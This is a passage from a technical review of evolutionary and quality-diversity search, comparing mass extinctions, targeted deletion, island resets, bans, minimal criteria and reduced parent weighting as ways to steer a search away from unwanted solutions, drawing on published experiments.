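In the robot model, the organisms are neural networks that control either a wheeled robot in a maze or an unstable two-legged walker. A robot's niche is the grid square where it finishes. The grid has 400 squares for the maze and 1,600 for the walker. To estimate a network's evolvability, Lehman and Miikkulainen mutated it 200 times and counted how many different niches the mutants reached. They again deleted all but five random niches, this time every 300, 600 or 900 generations or at random intervals between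 300 and 900. Each condition had 60 runs of 5,000 generations.

Evolvability ended significantly higher than in the control in every extinction condition on both tasks. Lehman and Miikkulainen also measured the rebound from each extinction by counting how many more niches the robots occupied ten generations later. The rebounds tended to grow during a run in all eight combinations of task and condition. In the maze with 600 generations between extinctions, the robots eventually occupied more niches than in the control, which had no extinctions.

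The extinctions sometimes produced better robots as well. The 600-generation interval significantly beat the control on both tasks, and the control never significantly beat any extinction condition. The farthest walk came from a run with 300-generation intervals and was almost twice as long as the control's best, though comparing single best runs depends heavily on luck. Lehman and Miikkulainen suggest that the interval may need tuning in short searches.

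### Extinctions in novelty search and on a grid

A companion paper, *Enhancing Divergent Search through Extinction Events*, also by Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), reports that extinctions raised evolvability in novelty search but gave no similar benefit in objective-based search. In the maze, extinctions lowered evolvability under objective-based search, according to the paper's *Supplemental Figures* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2015). A likely reason is that a lineage gains little by spreading out if selection keeps favouring the same few high-scoring behaviours.

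The study also tested a grid-based algorithm, this time sparing ten niches in each extinction. Without extinctions, evolvability in the maze peaked and then declined, and more frequent extinctions helped prevent the decline. Cully and Demiris, who describe the study as including MAP-Elites, report that in some setups, erasing all but ten solutions every 100,000 generations left the archive with 20% more filled cells and 50% higher average quality than it would have had without the deletions. Lehman and Miikkulainen call the grid method "behavioral grid search" in their captions, so it may have differed from standard MAP-Elites.

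### From random clearing to targeted deletion

The extinctions in the robot experiments spared niches at random, so they were not focused in the sense that matters to a developer. Miikkulainen nevertheless said of the experiments that "Focused destruction can lead to surprising outcomes", as quoted in a university news release, *Computer Scientists Find Mass Extinctions Can Accelerate Evolution* (Airhart, 2015). Airhart also reports that the extinctions cleared 90% of the niches, but the paper's rule spares five niches however many are occupied, which would clear almost 99% of a full maze grid.

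The experiments are good evidence that a large part of behaviour space does not stay empty after it is cleared. They don't show that the same must happen after targeted deletion, which selects much less strongly for lineages that refill empty cells. Suppose a MAP-Elites archive has 1,000 full cells and an unwanted behaviour occupies 40 of them. If the developer deletes those 40, every lineage with a member elsewhere survives, and a lineage that refills the whole region gains only 4% of the cells. By contrast, a random clearing that spares ten solutions empties 99% of the cells.

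Repeating the targeted deletion would probably add little selection for the ability to refill the region. The lineages that refill it lose those cells each time, so they benefit only if some of their offspring have meanwhile won cells outside it. This is a prediction from the rules of MAP-Elites. Even without such selection, neighbouring solutions may refill the region with the abilities they already have.

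Deleting most of the archive only once gives selection even less opportunity to favor the fastest lineages. The robot runs had 16 extinctions at the shortest regular interval and five at the longest, and each extinction gave those lineages another chance to spread.

For extinctions to have something to select, lineages must also differ in how well they spread and pass that difference on to their descendants. Lehman and Miikkulainen let the robots' mutation rates evolve, so a lineage could inherit a tendency to vary. When a language model writes every edit, much of the capacity for variation comes from the model, which all the lineages share, so extinctions have less to select. The Darwin Gödel Machine may be an exception, since its agents modify themselves.

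One practical advantage of random clearing is that the developer need not first identify the solutions with the unwanted trait. If 40 of 1,000 solutions have the trait and ten survive at random, there is about a 66% chance that none of the ten has it. But the clearing also destroys about 950 harmless solutions, and it works badly for common traits. If 300 solutions have the trait, the chance that none of the ten survivors has it is less than 3%.

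### Clearing an archive selectively or temporarily

In *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, Feiden and Garcke (2023) select the survivors of each extinction by behaviour and quality instead of at random. Their algorithm keeps 72 neural-network controllers in an archive without a grid. Every twentieth generation, it shrinks the archive to 20 by repeatedly finding the two controllers with the most similar behaviour and deleting the worse one. The archive stays at 20 while the algorithm tests that generation's 100 offspring, and it is full again after 52 more offspring.

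Like other rules that delete solutions from crowded regions, this one tends to keep isolated solutions. A developer could not rely on it to remove an unusual behaviour, because the only example of that behaviour would be among the solutions most likely to survive.

Feiden and Garcke tested the algorithm on 100 small mazes with six random seeds. It solved between 89.5% and 94.2% of them, depending on the behaviour descriptor, while MAP-Elites solved between 86.8% and 87.8%. They credit the extinctions with improving exploration, but their results table doesn't include the algorithm without extinctions. The smaller archive may explain part of the gain, since the MAP-Elites grids had between 1,024 and 4,096 cells and MAP-Elites could therefore choose parents from many more solutions.

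*Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (2021) compares searches with and without archive resets on the task of finding varied decks for the card game Hearthstone. In each round, MAP-Elites builds a temporary archive using a model's predictions of how decks will perform, and the game engine then tests the elites. When the algorithm kept the temporary archive for the next round instead of starting a new one, both QD-score and coverage were lower.

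The paper suggests that this happens because each new archive has gaps in different places, so several archives together cover more than one that the algorithm keeps extending. The reset also loses little, because decks that the game engine has already tested remain in a separate archive. A developer with only one archive would lose the tested solutions by clearing it.

### Resetting weak islands in program search

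Searches that use language models to write programs also use mass deletion. An early example is FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied to open problems in mathematics in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch divides its programs among islands, which are populations that evolve separately. Every four hours, it deletes every program on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each of those islands with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. *Improving Neuroevolution Using Island Extinction and Repopulation* (2020) had already proposed extinctions for islands of neural networks, to stop the search from settling too early.

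Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare each island to a separate experiment. Some experiments get stuck with programs that are hard to improve. A reset replaces them with new experiments that start from better programs, so that effort goes towards the best programs found so far. FunSearch does not block deleted programs from returning, so a surviving island may produce one again.

Island resets can even spread an unwanted trait if programs with that trait score highly. Suppose there are ten islands, and only the top program on the best island has the trait. Each of the five emptied islands has a one-in-five chance of receiving a copy of that program, so there is a 67% chance that at least one does. On average, the reset doubles the number of islands with the trait from one to two. A trait confined to weak islands would disappear, but only because the programs there scored badly.

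A low score can also mean that the search has barely explored an island. For this reason, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *QUBE*, changed the rule for choosing which islands to reset. They group programs with identical test results into clusters and rate each cluster C at step t:

$$\tilde Q_t(C)=Q_t(C)+k\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(C)}}$$

Here Q is the average score of the cluster's offspring, N is the number of times the search has used the cluster's programs as parents, and k sets the weight given to uncertainty. Each island gets the rating of its best cluster, and the search resets the lower-rated half of the islands.

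With k = 0.2 after 10,000 steps, a cluster whose offspring average 0.6 after 1,000 uses is rated 0.62. A cluster whose offspring average 0.5 after ten uses is rated 0.69, so the second cluster's island is more likely to survive. QUBE outperformed FunSearch, but it also used the new rating to choose parents, so the overall gain does not show how much the reset rule contributed.

Other systems restart islands differently. *Explainable AI-assisted Optimization for Feynman Integral Reduction* (2025) applies FunSearch to a calculation in particle physics. *TIDE* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) searches for methods of solving optimisation problems, such as finding short routes. *Evolving Towards Better Codes* (2026) uses the ShinkaEvolve system to look for error-correcting codes.

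| Search | When an island restarts | What it starts from |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | every four hours, if it is in the lower-scoring half | the best program from a random surviving island |
| Particle physics | at regular intervals, if it is among the worst | the best programs from the top two islands |
| QUBE | after a set number of new programs, if it is in the lower-rated half | a program from the best cluster of a random surviving island |
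| TIDE | after a long period without improvement | a hybrid of the best program overall and the island's own best |
| Error-correcting codes | after six generations without a better score, as a new island | a program from the archive |

According to the particle-physics paper, regular clearing maintains diversity. It may do so once the new populations have diverged, but at first it replaces several different populations with copies of the same two programs.

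It is hard to tell how much the deletion itself helps, because each reset both deletes weak programs and copies strong ones to other islands. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026), which uses an extended FunSearch for comparison, notes that the islands evolve independently between resets. A search without resets would therefore lose both effects. Romera-Paredes and colleagues refer to ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), but their main paper gives no numbers for FunSearch without resets.

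A fairer test would let islands share good programs without wiping out any island. *FunFuzz* (2026), which uses a language model to write programs that expose compiler faults, has a "soft migration" mechanism intended to relieve stagnation while preserving what each island has built up. Its developers chose the migration settings in preliminary experiments and then kept them fixed, so their main evaluations do not show what difference sharing made.

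For a developer who wants to remove a particular trait, the program that restarts an island matters as much as the deletion. TIDE prompts the language model to combine the best program overall with specialised mechanisms from the stagnant island's best program, so a trait in the old program could survive the reset. In the search for error-correcting codes, a new island can start from an archived program, so an unwanted program deleted from every island could return from the archive the next time an island stagnates.

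## Barring solutions from entry or reproduction instead of deleting them

Deleting a solution removes it once but leaves the rules of the search unchanged. A developer can instead change the rules so that similar solutions cannot enter the archive, or rarely become parents, for the rest of the run. Researchers have tested several such rules, but usually to help a search reach a goal or produce usable designs rather than to keep it away from something harmful.

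### How each rule treats a newcomer

Suppose the developer objects to a solution of quality 0.9, and the search later produces a similar solution of quality 0.2. If the rest of the population is elsewhere, the rules of the two algorithms imply these outcomes for the newcomer:

| Rule | Novelty search | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|
| One-off deletion | scores highly and probably breeds | enters the empty cell and can breed |
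| Barred record | gets a low novelty score | loses to the stored quality of 0.9 |
| Region closed to new entries | keeps scoring highly if only the archive is closed | never enters, whatever its quality |
| Minimal criterion | scores zero if it fails the test | never enters if it fails the test |
| Lower weight as a parent | survives as usual but rarely breeds | enters its cell as usual but rarely breeds |

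Of these rules, only deletion removes solutions already in the archive. A developer would probably delete those first and then use another rule to stop them from coming back.

### Remembering a solution without breeding from it

A barred solution stays in the archive, but the algorithm may not use it as a parent. Novelty search already treats its whole archive this way, so the developer only has to remove the unwanted solution from the population and keep its archive entry. In the earlier example with entries at 4.8 and 5.1, keeping the entries gives a new solution at 5 a novelty score of 0.15, whereas deleting them would raise its score to 2.

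The developer can strengthen the record of an unwanted solution by storing k copies of it, where k is the number of neighbours used to calculate the novelty score. No solution can then score more than its distance from the unwanted one, and an exact repeat scores zero. But a low score keeps the search away only while other regions score higher, so the search could still return late in a run.

In MAP-Elites, a solution barred from reproduction keeps its cell, but the algorithm skips that cell when it picks parents. Only a better solution can enter the cell, just as when a developer deletes an elite but keeps its stored quality. If the developer barred only the original solution, its replacement can reproduce, even if it does the same thing more effectively. Barring the cell prevents this, but it also means that harmless solutions that land there can never reproduce.

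Keeping records of barred solutions also helps when archives have a fixed size. In the five-solution example under Dominated Novelty Search, deleting C and D raised the score of their less fit neighbour B from 2.67 to 5. If the developer stores C and D outside the five places but still counts them as competitors, B's score stays at 2.67. Calamita and colleagues found that adding a memory of past solutions to this algorithm reduced coverage. Their memory held all kinds of solutions, so a short list of only unwanted ones should reduce coverage less.

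If a language model writes the offspring, the developer also has to keep barred programs out of its prompts.

### Closing a region

A developer can close a region of a MAP-Elites archive by marking its cells and having the algorithm discard every offspring that lands in them. The marked cells stay empty and never supply parents, but solutions just outside can still produce offspring inside. In the earlier example of an archive with 1,000 elites, ten of which bordered the region, about one offspring in 1,000 landed there, so discarding them would waste only about 0.1% of evaluations. The waste could be much larger if the mutation operator pushes offspring towards the closed region, as an operator that raises quality may do.

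The same ban can backfire in novelty search by making the forbidden region permanently attractive. Suppose no solution between positions 4 and 6 may enter the archive. A solution at position 5 is then always at least 1 away from every entry, so with k = 2 its score against the archive alone never drops below 1, while scores in the rest of the explored range fall towards zero as the archive grows.

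To avoid this, the developer should close the population to solutions from the region but let the archive record them. The algorithm then evaluates each new solution in the region and stores its descriptor, but never selects it as a parent. These records also lower the novelty scores of solutions just outside the region, which would otherwise have archived neighbours on only one side. Without the records, the population could gather along the border, where its offspring are most likely to fall inside the region.

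### Minimal criteria

A minimal criterion tests the solution itself rather than its position in behavior space. Lehman and Stanley introduced the idea to novelty search in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). They argued that every successful organism has to survive and reproduce, so natural evolution finds many ways of doing the same thing. In their algorithm, solutions that meet the criterion receive their normal novelty score, and the rest receive zero.

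Lehman and Stanley tested a minimal criterion in mazes without outer walls. According to *Constrained novelty search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2015), the version with the criterion performed better because it did not keep exploring outside the maze. Lehman and Stanley also warned that if a criterion is so strict that every solution fails, all solutions score zero and the search becomes random. They suggested starting the population with at least one solution known to pass.

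A developer worried about a particular trait could make the criterion that a solution must not have it. In MAP-Elites, this would keep out every solution that fails the test for the trait, whichever cell it belongs to. The rule could therefore exclude robot controllers with jerky movements even if they are scattered across the map, whereas closing a region would exclude only those inside it. However, the test may miss some solutions that have the trait, and selection may favour them.

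In novelty search, the developer must also decide whether solutions that fail still count as neighbours. Liapis and colleagues point out that this is unclear when a penalty is added to a novelty score. Suppose the entries at 4.8 and 5.1 both have the unwanted trait, and a harmless solution appears at 5. It scores 0.15 if the two entries count as neighbours and 2 if they don't. Counting them discourages harmless solutions nearby, but ignoring them encourages the search to return to that area, where it may produce more solutions with the trait.

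A fixed criterion can be too easy or too strict, so some researchers adjust it during the run. Gomes and colleagues tested a progressive version that sets the threshold at the median fitness of the current generation. Solutions above it receive their normal novelty score, and those below it receive zero. The rule penalises about half of the population, however good the population becomes.

Gomes and colleagues compared the progressive version with ordinary novelty search in the six mazes they had used to study archives. It did better in two of the less deceptive mazes, zigzag and star. Getting closer to the exit is a reliable sign of progress in zigzag and a mostly reliable one in star, which has a few small traps. The progressive version did worse in two highly deceptive mazes, hard and multi. Across all six mazes, a larger share of its solutions could solve the maze, but its runs did not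 succeed significantly more often. The researchers attribute its weak results to deception, since earlier studies had used it successfully on other tasks.

A likely explanation is that the median bar favours robots in dead ends near the exit and gives a score of zero to many robots whose descendants would reach the exit.

Two other methods solved the mazes significantly more often than either of these. One adds novelty and fitness with equal weight, and the other treats them as separate goals. Both let a solution with low fitness survive if it is novel enough. The method with separate goals also explored almost as evenly as ordinary novelty search. These results show that a strict cut-off can do more harm than a softer preference based on the same information. They do not show how well a criterion keeps a search out of an unwanted region, because all of these methods used fitness to help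 the robot reach an exit.

Some searches rely mainly on a minimal criterion. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes together with the agents that had to solve them. A single run produced many kinds of maze and many successful paths through them, without a behaviour descriptor or a novelty archive. Since a developer has no archive to edit in such a search, the criterion itself would be an obvious place to intervene.

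A program may not be able to test for every trait that a person would recognise. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest letting people select solutions or step in to stop a harmful one. They cite an experiment in which human choices made novelty search more efficient, and propose testing whether such choices can also make its solutions safer. Because people cannot judge every solution that a long run produces, Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest training a model of human preferences to help.

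Testing solutions one at a time can also let an archive admit two agents that each pass the test but cause harm together. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) warns that harmful behaviour can emerge among several agents even if each has harmless incentives.

### How a ban can block something wanted

Any rule that stops a solution from reproducing can also prevent useful descendants. Mouret and Clune say the best way to find a solution for one cell may be to mutate a solution from a distant cell, which they call goal switching. If solutions in the distant cell can't reproduce, the search loses that route.

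Suppose ten cells form a row, and the search has filled the first four from the left. Parents are chosen at random from the filled cells. One in ten of a cell's offspring lands in the next cell to the right, and one in 1,000 skips a cell. The search needs about 90 offspring on average to fill cell 5 and then cell 6. If the developer has closed cell 5, the search has to skip it to reach cell 6, which takes about 4,000 offspring on average. If mutation can't skip a cell, the search never finds anything beyond cell 5.

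Closing cell 5 does little harm once cell 6 has an elite, because the search can fill cells 7 to 10 from there. A map with more dimensions may also offer a way round the closed cell.

A one-off deletion does less harm here. If the developer empties cell 5 but leaves it open, it takes about 40 offspring to refill, and the search can then continue to the right. The ban blocks this recovery, so it lasts longer but does more harm when the unwanted solution is a stepping stone. Covert and colleagues blocked every harmful mutation in an experiment with digital organisms, and the populations ended up less fit, which is evidence for this harm.

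Engineers face a similar problem when they search for designs that must satisfy constraints. Liapis and colleagues describe the usual objection that discarding every design that breaks a constraint also discards useful genetic material. The best permitted design is also often right at the edge of what is allowed. For example, the cheapest machine part may only just meet the safety limit. A search that can approach this edge from both sides has more ways to find that design. If the permitted designs form several separate regions, discarding everything outside them may also trap the search in one region.

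### Keeping rule-breakers in a separate population

Liapis and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by letting rule-breaking solutions reproduce in a separate population. Parents mate only within their own population, but their offspring move to the other one if they belong there. They tried two versions of the method, both of which select for novelty in the main population. In the second population, the guided version favours solutions that are closer to meeting the rules, while the dual version favours novelty.

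They tested both on maps for strategy games. A map is playable only if every base has an open path to every other base and to all the resources. On the largest maps, only 10 in a million random designs were playable. Each method had a total population of 100 and ran 50 times, for 100 generations each time.

The table shows the results for the largest maps. Diversity is the average share of tiles that differ between two playable maps in the final population. The runs in the first two columns and the seeded runs used mainly crossover, with a 1% chance of mutation. The seeded runs started with one playable map that the researchers had drawn by hand. The last column shows unseeded runs that used only mutation.

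| Method | Runs that found a playable map | Diversity | Diversity when seeded | Diversity with mutation only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary novelty search | 34 of 50 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Minimal criterion | 7 of 50 | 0.176 | 0.274 | 0.540 |
| Two populations, guided | 50 of 50 | 0.361 | 0.360 | 0.544 |
| Two populations, dual | 30 of 50 | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.523 |

The minimal criterion usually failed to find a playable map because it gave the search no guidance until one appeared. Seeding solved that problem, but the resulting maps were still less diverse than those from either two-population method. This suggests that discarding rule-breaking offspring continued to limit diversity even after the search had playable maps to work from.

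With mutation alone, the advantage almost disappeared. Crossover may depend more on material from the second population because it can only rearrange what the parents already have, while mutation can add new map features directly. Liapis and colleagues caution that mutation's high diversity may partly reflect how they measured it, since changing tiles at random makes maps look different by definition.

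The minimal criterion produced significantly less diverse maps than the guided method in 28 of the 42 settings compared, and significantly less diverse maps than the dual method in 28 of the 42. Most of the exceptions had small populations. The minimal criterion kept more playable maps in all but one setting, because it stopped unplayable maps from reproducing once a playable one had appeared. Even so, only about 32 of its 100 maps were playable at the largest map size in the unseeded runs with mutation alone.

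The method also needs to protect the permitted solutions, so Liapis and colleagues required them to produce at least half of all offspring. With crossover on the largest map size, the dual version ended with an average of 44.1 playable maps under this rule and 1.2 without it.

Khalifa, Lee and colleagues applied a similar idea to MAP-Elites in *Talakat*, combining the grid with separate treatment of permitted and rule-breaking solutions. They used it to design levels for games in which players dodge many projectiles.

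In the row of ten cells, a second population would let the unwanted solution in cell 5 produce offspring that reach cell 6, and offspring that passed the test could then join the main population. Search can reach cell 6 this way only because the unwanted solution, or one like it, keeps reproducing. In the experiments with game maps, roughly half or more of the final population was unplayable.

An unplayable map is useless but harmless. If the second population contained dangerous programs, the developer would have to store and run them throughout the search, and some could enter the main population. If 50 offspring with the trait appear in each generation and the test has a 2% chance of missing each one, there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one per generation.

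The two versions would create different risks. The guided version pushes solutions that break the rules towards the limit of what is allowed, so many that come to satisfy the rules may only just do so. The dual version rewards rule-breaking solutions for being different from one another, which might find more routes to useful solutions but could also produce new kinds of unwanted behaviour. It would be a poor choice if the unwanted solutions are dangerous to run.

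### Breeding less often near an unwanted region

A developer can let solutions in or near an unwanted region enter the archive but give them a smaller chance of becoming parents. The search can still follow some routes through the region, but it does so less often.

Suppose the developer empties the region in the earlier archive of 1,000 elites and gives the ten elites at the region's border 1% of their normal weight. The chance that an offspring lands in the region falls from about 0.001 to about 0.00002, so the region has an 82% chance of staying empty for 10,000 offspring. That chance was only about 0.03% when the developer instead deleted the border elites and they returned within 2,000 offspring. Unlike the deletion, the lower weight also applies to any elites that later occupy the border cells. However, solutions will almost certainly return to the region within a million offspring.

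The shape of the weighting matters as well as its strength. Calamita and colleagues ranked parents by a chosen property and picked parent i with probability

$$P(i) \propto e^{r_i/\tau}$$

Here r is the parent's rank, scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and a smaller τ makes the preference stronger. A developer could rank parents by their distance from an unwanted region.

With their moderate setting of τ = 0.5, the closest 4% of parents would still produce about 1.3% of the offspring. With their strong setting of τ = 0.1, that share would fall to about 0.002%, but the most distant tenth of the archive would produce most of the offspring. That kind of concentration reduced coverage in Calamita and colleagues' experiments.

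A simpler rule avoids that trade-off. If the developer gives 40 unwanted elites in an archive of 1,000 a weight of 0.01 and leaves the others at 1, the 40 together produce about 0.04% of the offspring. Each of the other 960 becomes only about 4% more likely to be chosen. Calamita and colleagues did not test this kind of rule or try to avoid a region, so its drawbacks in a real search are unknown.

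In novelty search, the weight has to counteract the novelty score. If a solution in an emptied region scores 2 and the rest of the population scores about 0.1, multiplying its score by 0.1 still leaves it with twice the score of the others. The weight would have to be below 0.05 to bring its score under theirs. A barred record would make this easier by keeping the unweighted score low.

### Solutions that the search should never evaluate

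The search can delete a solution only after finding it. Most bans and minimal criteria also act after evaluation, because the algorithm has to run a solution to learn where it belongs in the archive or whether it meets the criterion. A simulated robot can hit a wall without harm, but during evaluation a real robot can break or a program can delete real files.

Ecoffet and colleagues call the harder problem selective discovery. They ask how a search can find good solutions "without ever evaluating catastrophic ones", and what resources it would need to do this with a given level of confidence. They also propose two benchmarks.

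The first uses the innovation engine, a MAP-Elites system by Nguyen and colleagues that evolves images and has a niche for each category an image-recognition network can identify. The developer gives the algorithm lists of wanted and unwanted niches. The search has to reach a high score in every wanted niche without finding a high-scoring solution for any unwanted one. It can do this by changing which niches supply parents. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it might use how closely the niches are related in meaning, for example by breeding less often from categories that resemble an unwanted one.

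The second benchmark requires novelty search to discover as many new robot controllers as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. A single crash counts as a failure, so this benchmark is stricter than the first, which tolerates poor solutions in unwanted niches.

A developer cannot pass either test by deleting failures afterwards. Deletion may reduce later failures by removing their parents, but it cannot undo the first one. Closing the unwanted cells has the same limitation. Lowering the weight of nearby parents could help from the start if the developer knows in advance which parents are likely to produce unwanted offspring.

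Nobody appears to have published results for either benchmark, and no constrained or safe quality-diversity study from 2025 or 2026 seems to come close, though the search covered only some preprints and such work may exist elsewhere. The experiments on constrained novelty search do not answer the question, because their algorithms evaluate rule-breaking solutions freely and use them as parents.

To avoid evaluating unwanted solutions, the search must identify them before they run. This is easy for traits visible in the design, such as the percentage of bone in a soft robot. For traits that appear only in behaviour, the developer could train a model to predict which offspring are unwanted. If one offspring in 1,000 is unwanted and the model detects 95% of the unwanted ones, a search that produces 10,000 offspring would run an average of 0.5 unwanted solutions instead of ten, but would still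 have a 39% chance of running at least one.

Keeping barred records instead of deleting them would help train such a model by providing examples of what to avoid. But somebody has to obtain the first examples by running unwanted solutions or testing them in a safer setting such as a simulator. A search for novelty also keeps producing solutions unlike any in the training data, where the model's predictions are least reliable. A developer could reject everything the model is unsure about, but that would exclude many of the new solutions the search is meant to find.
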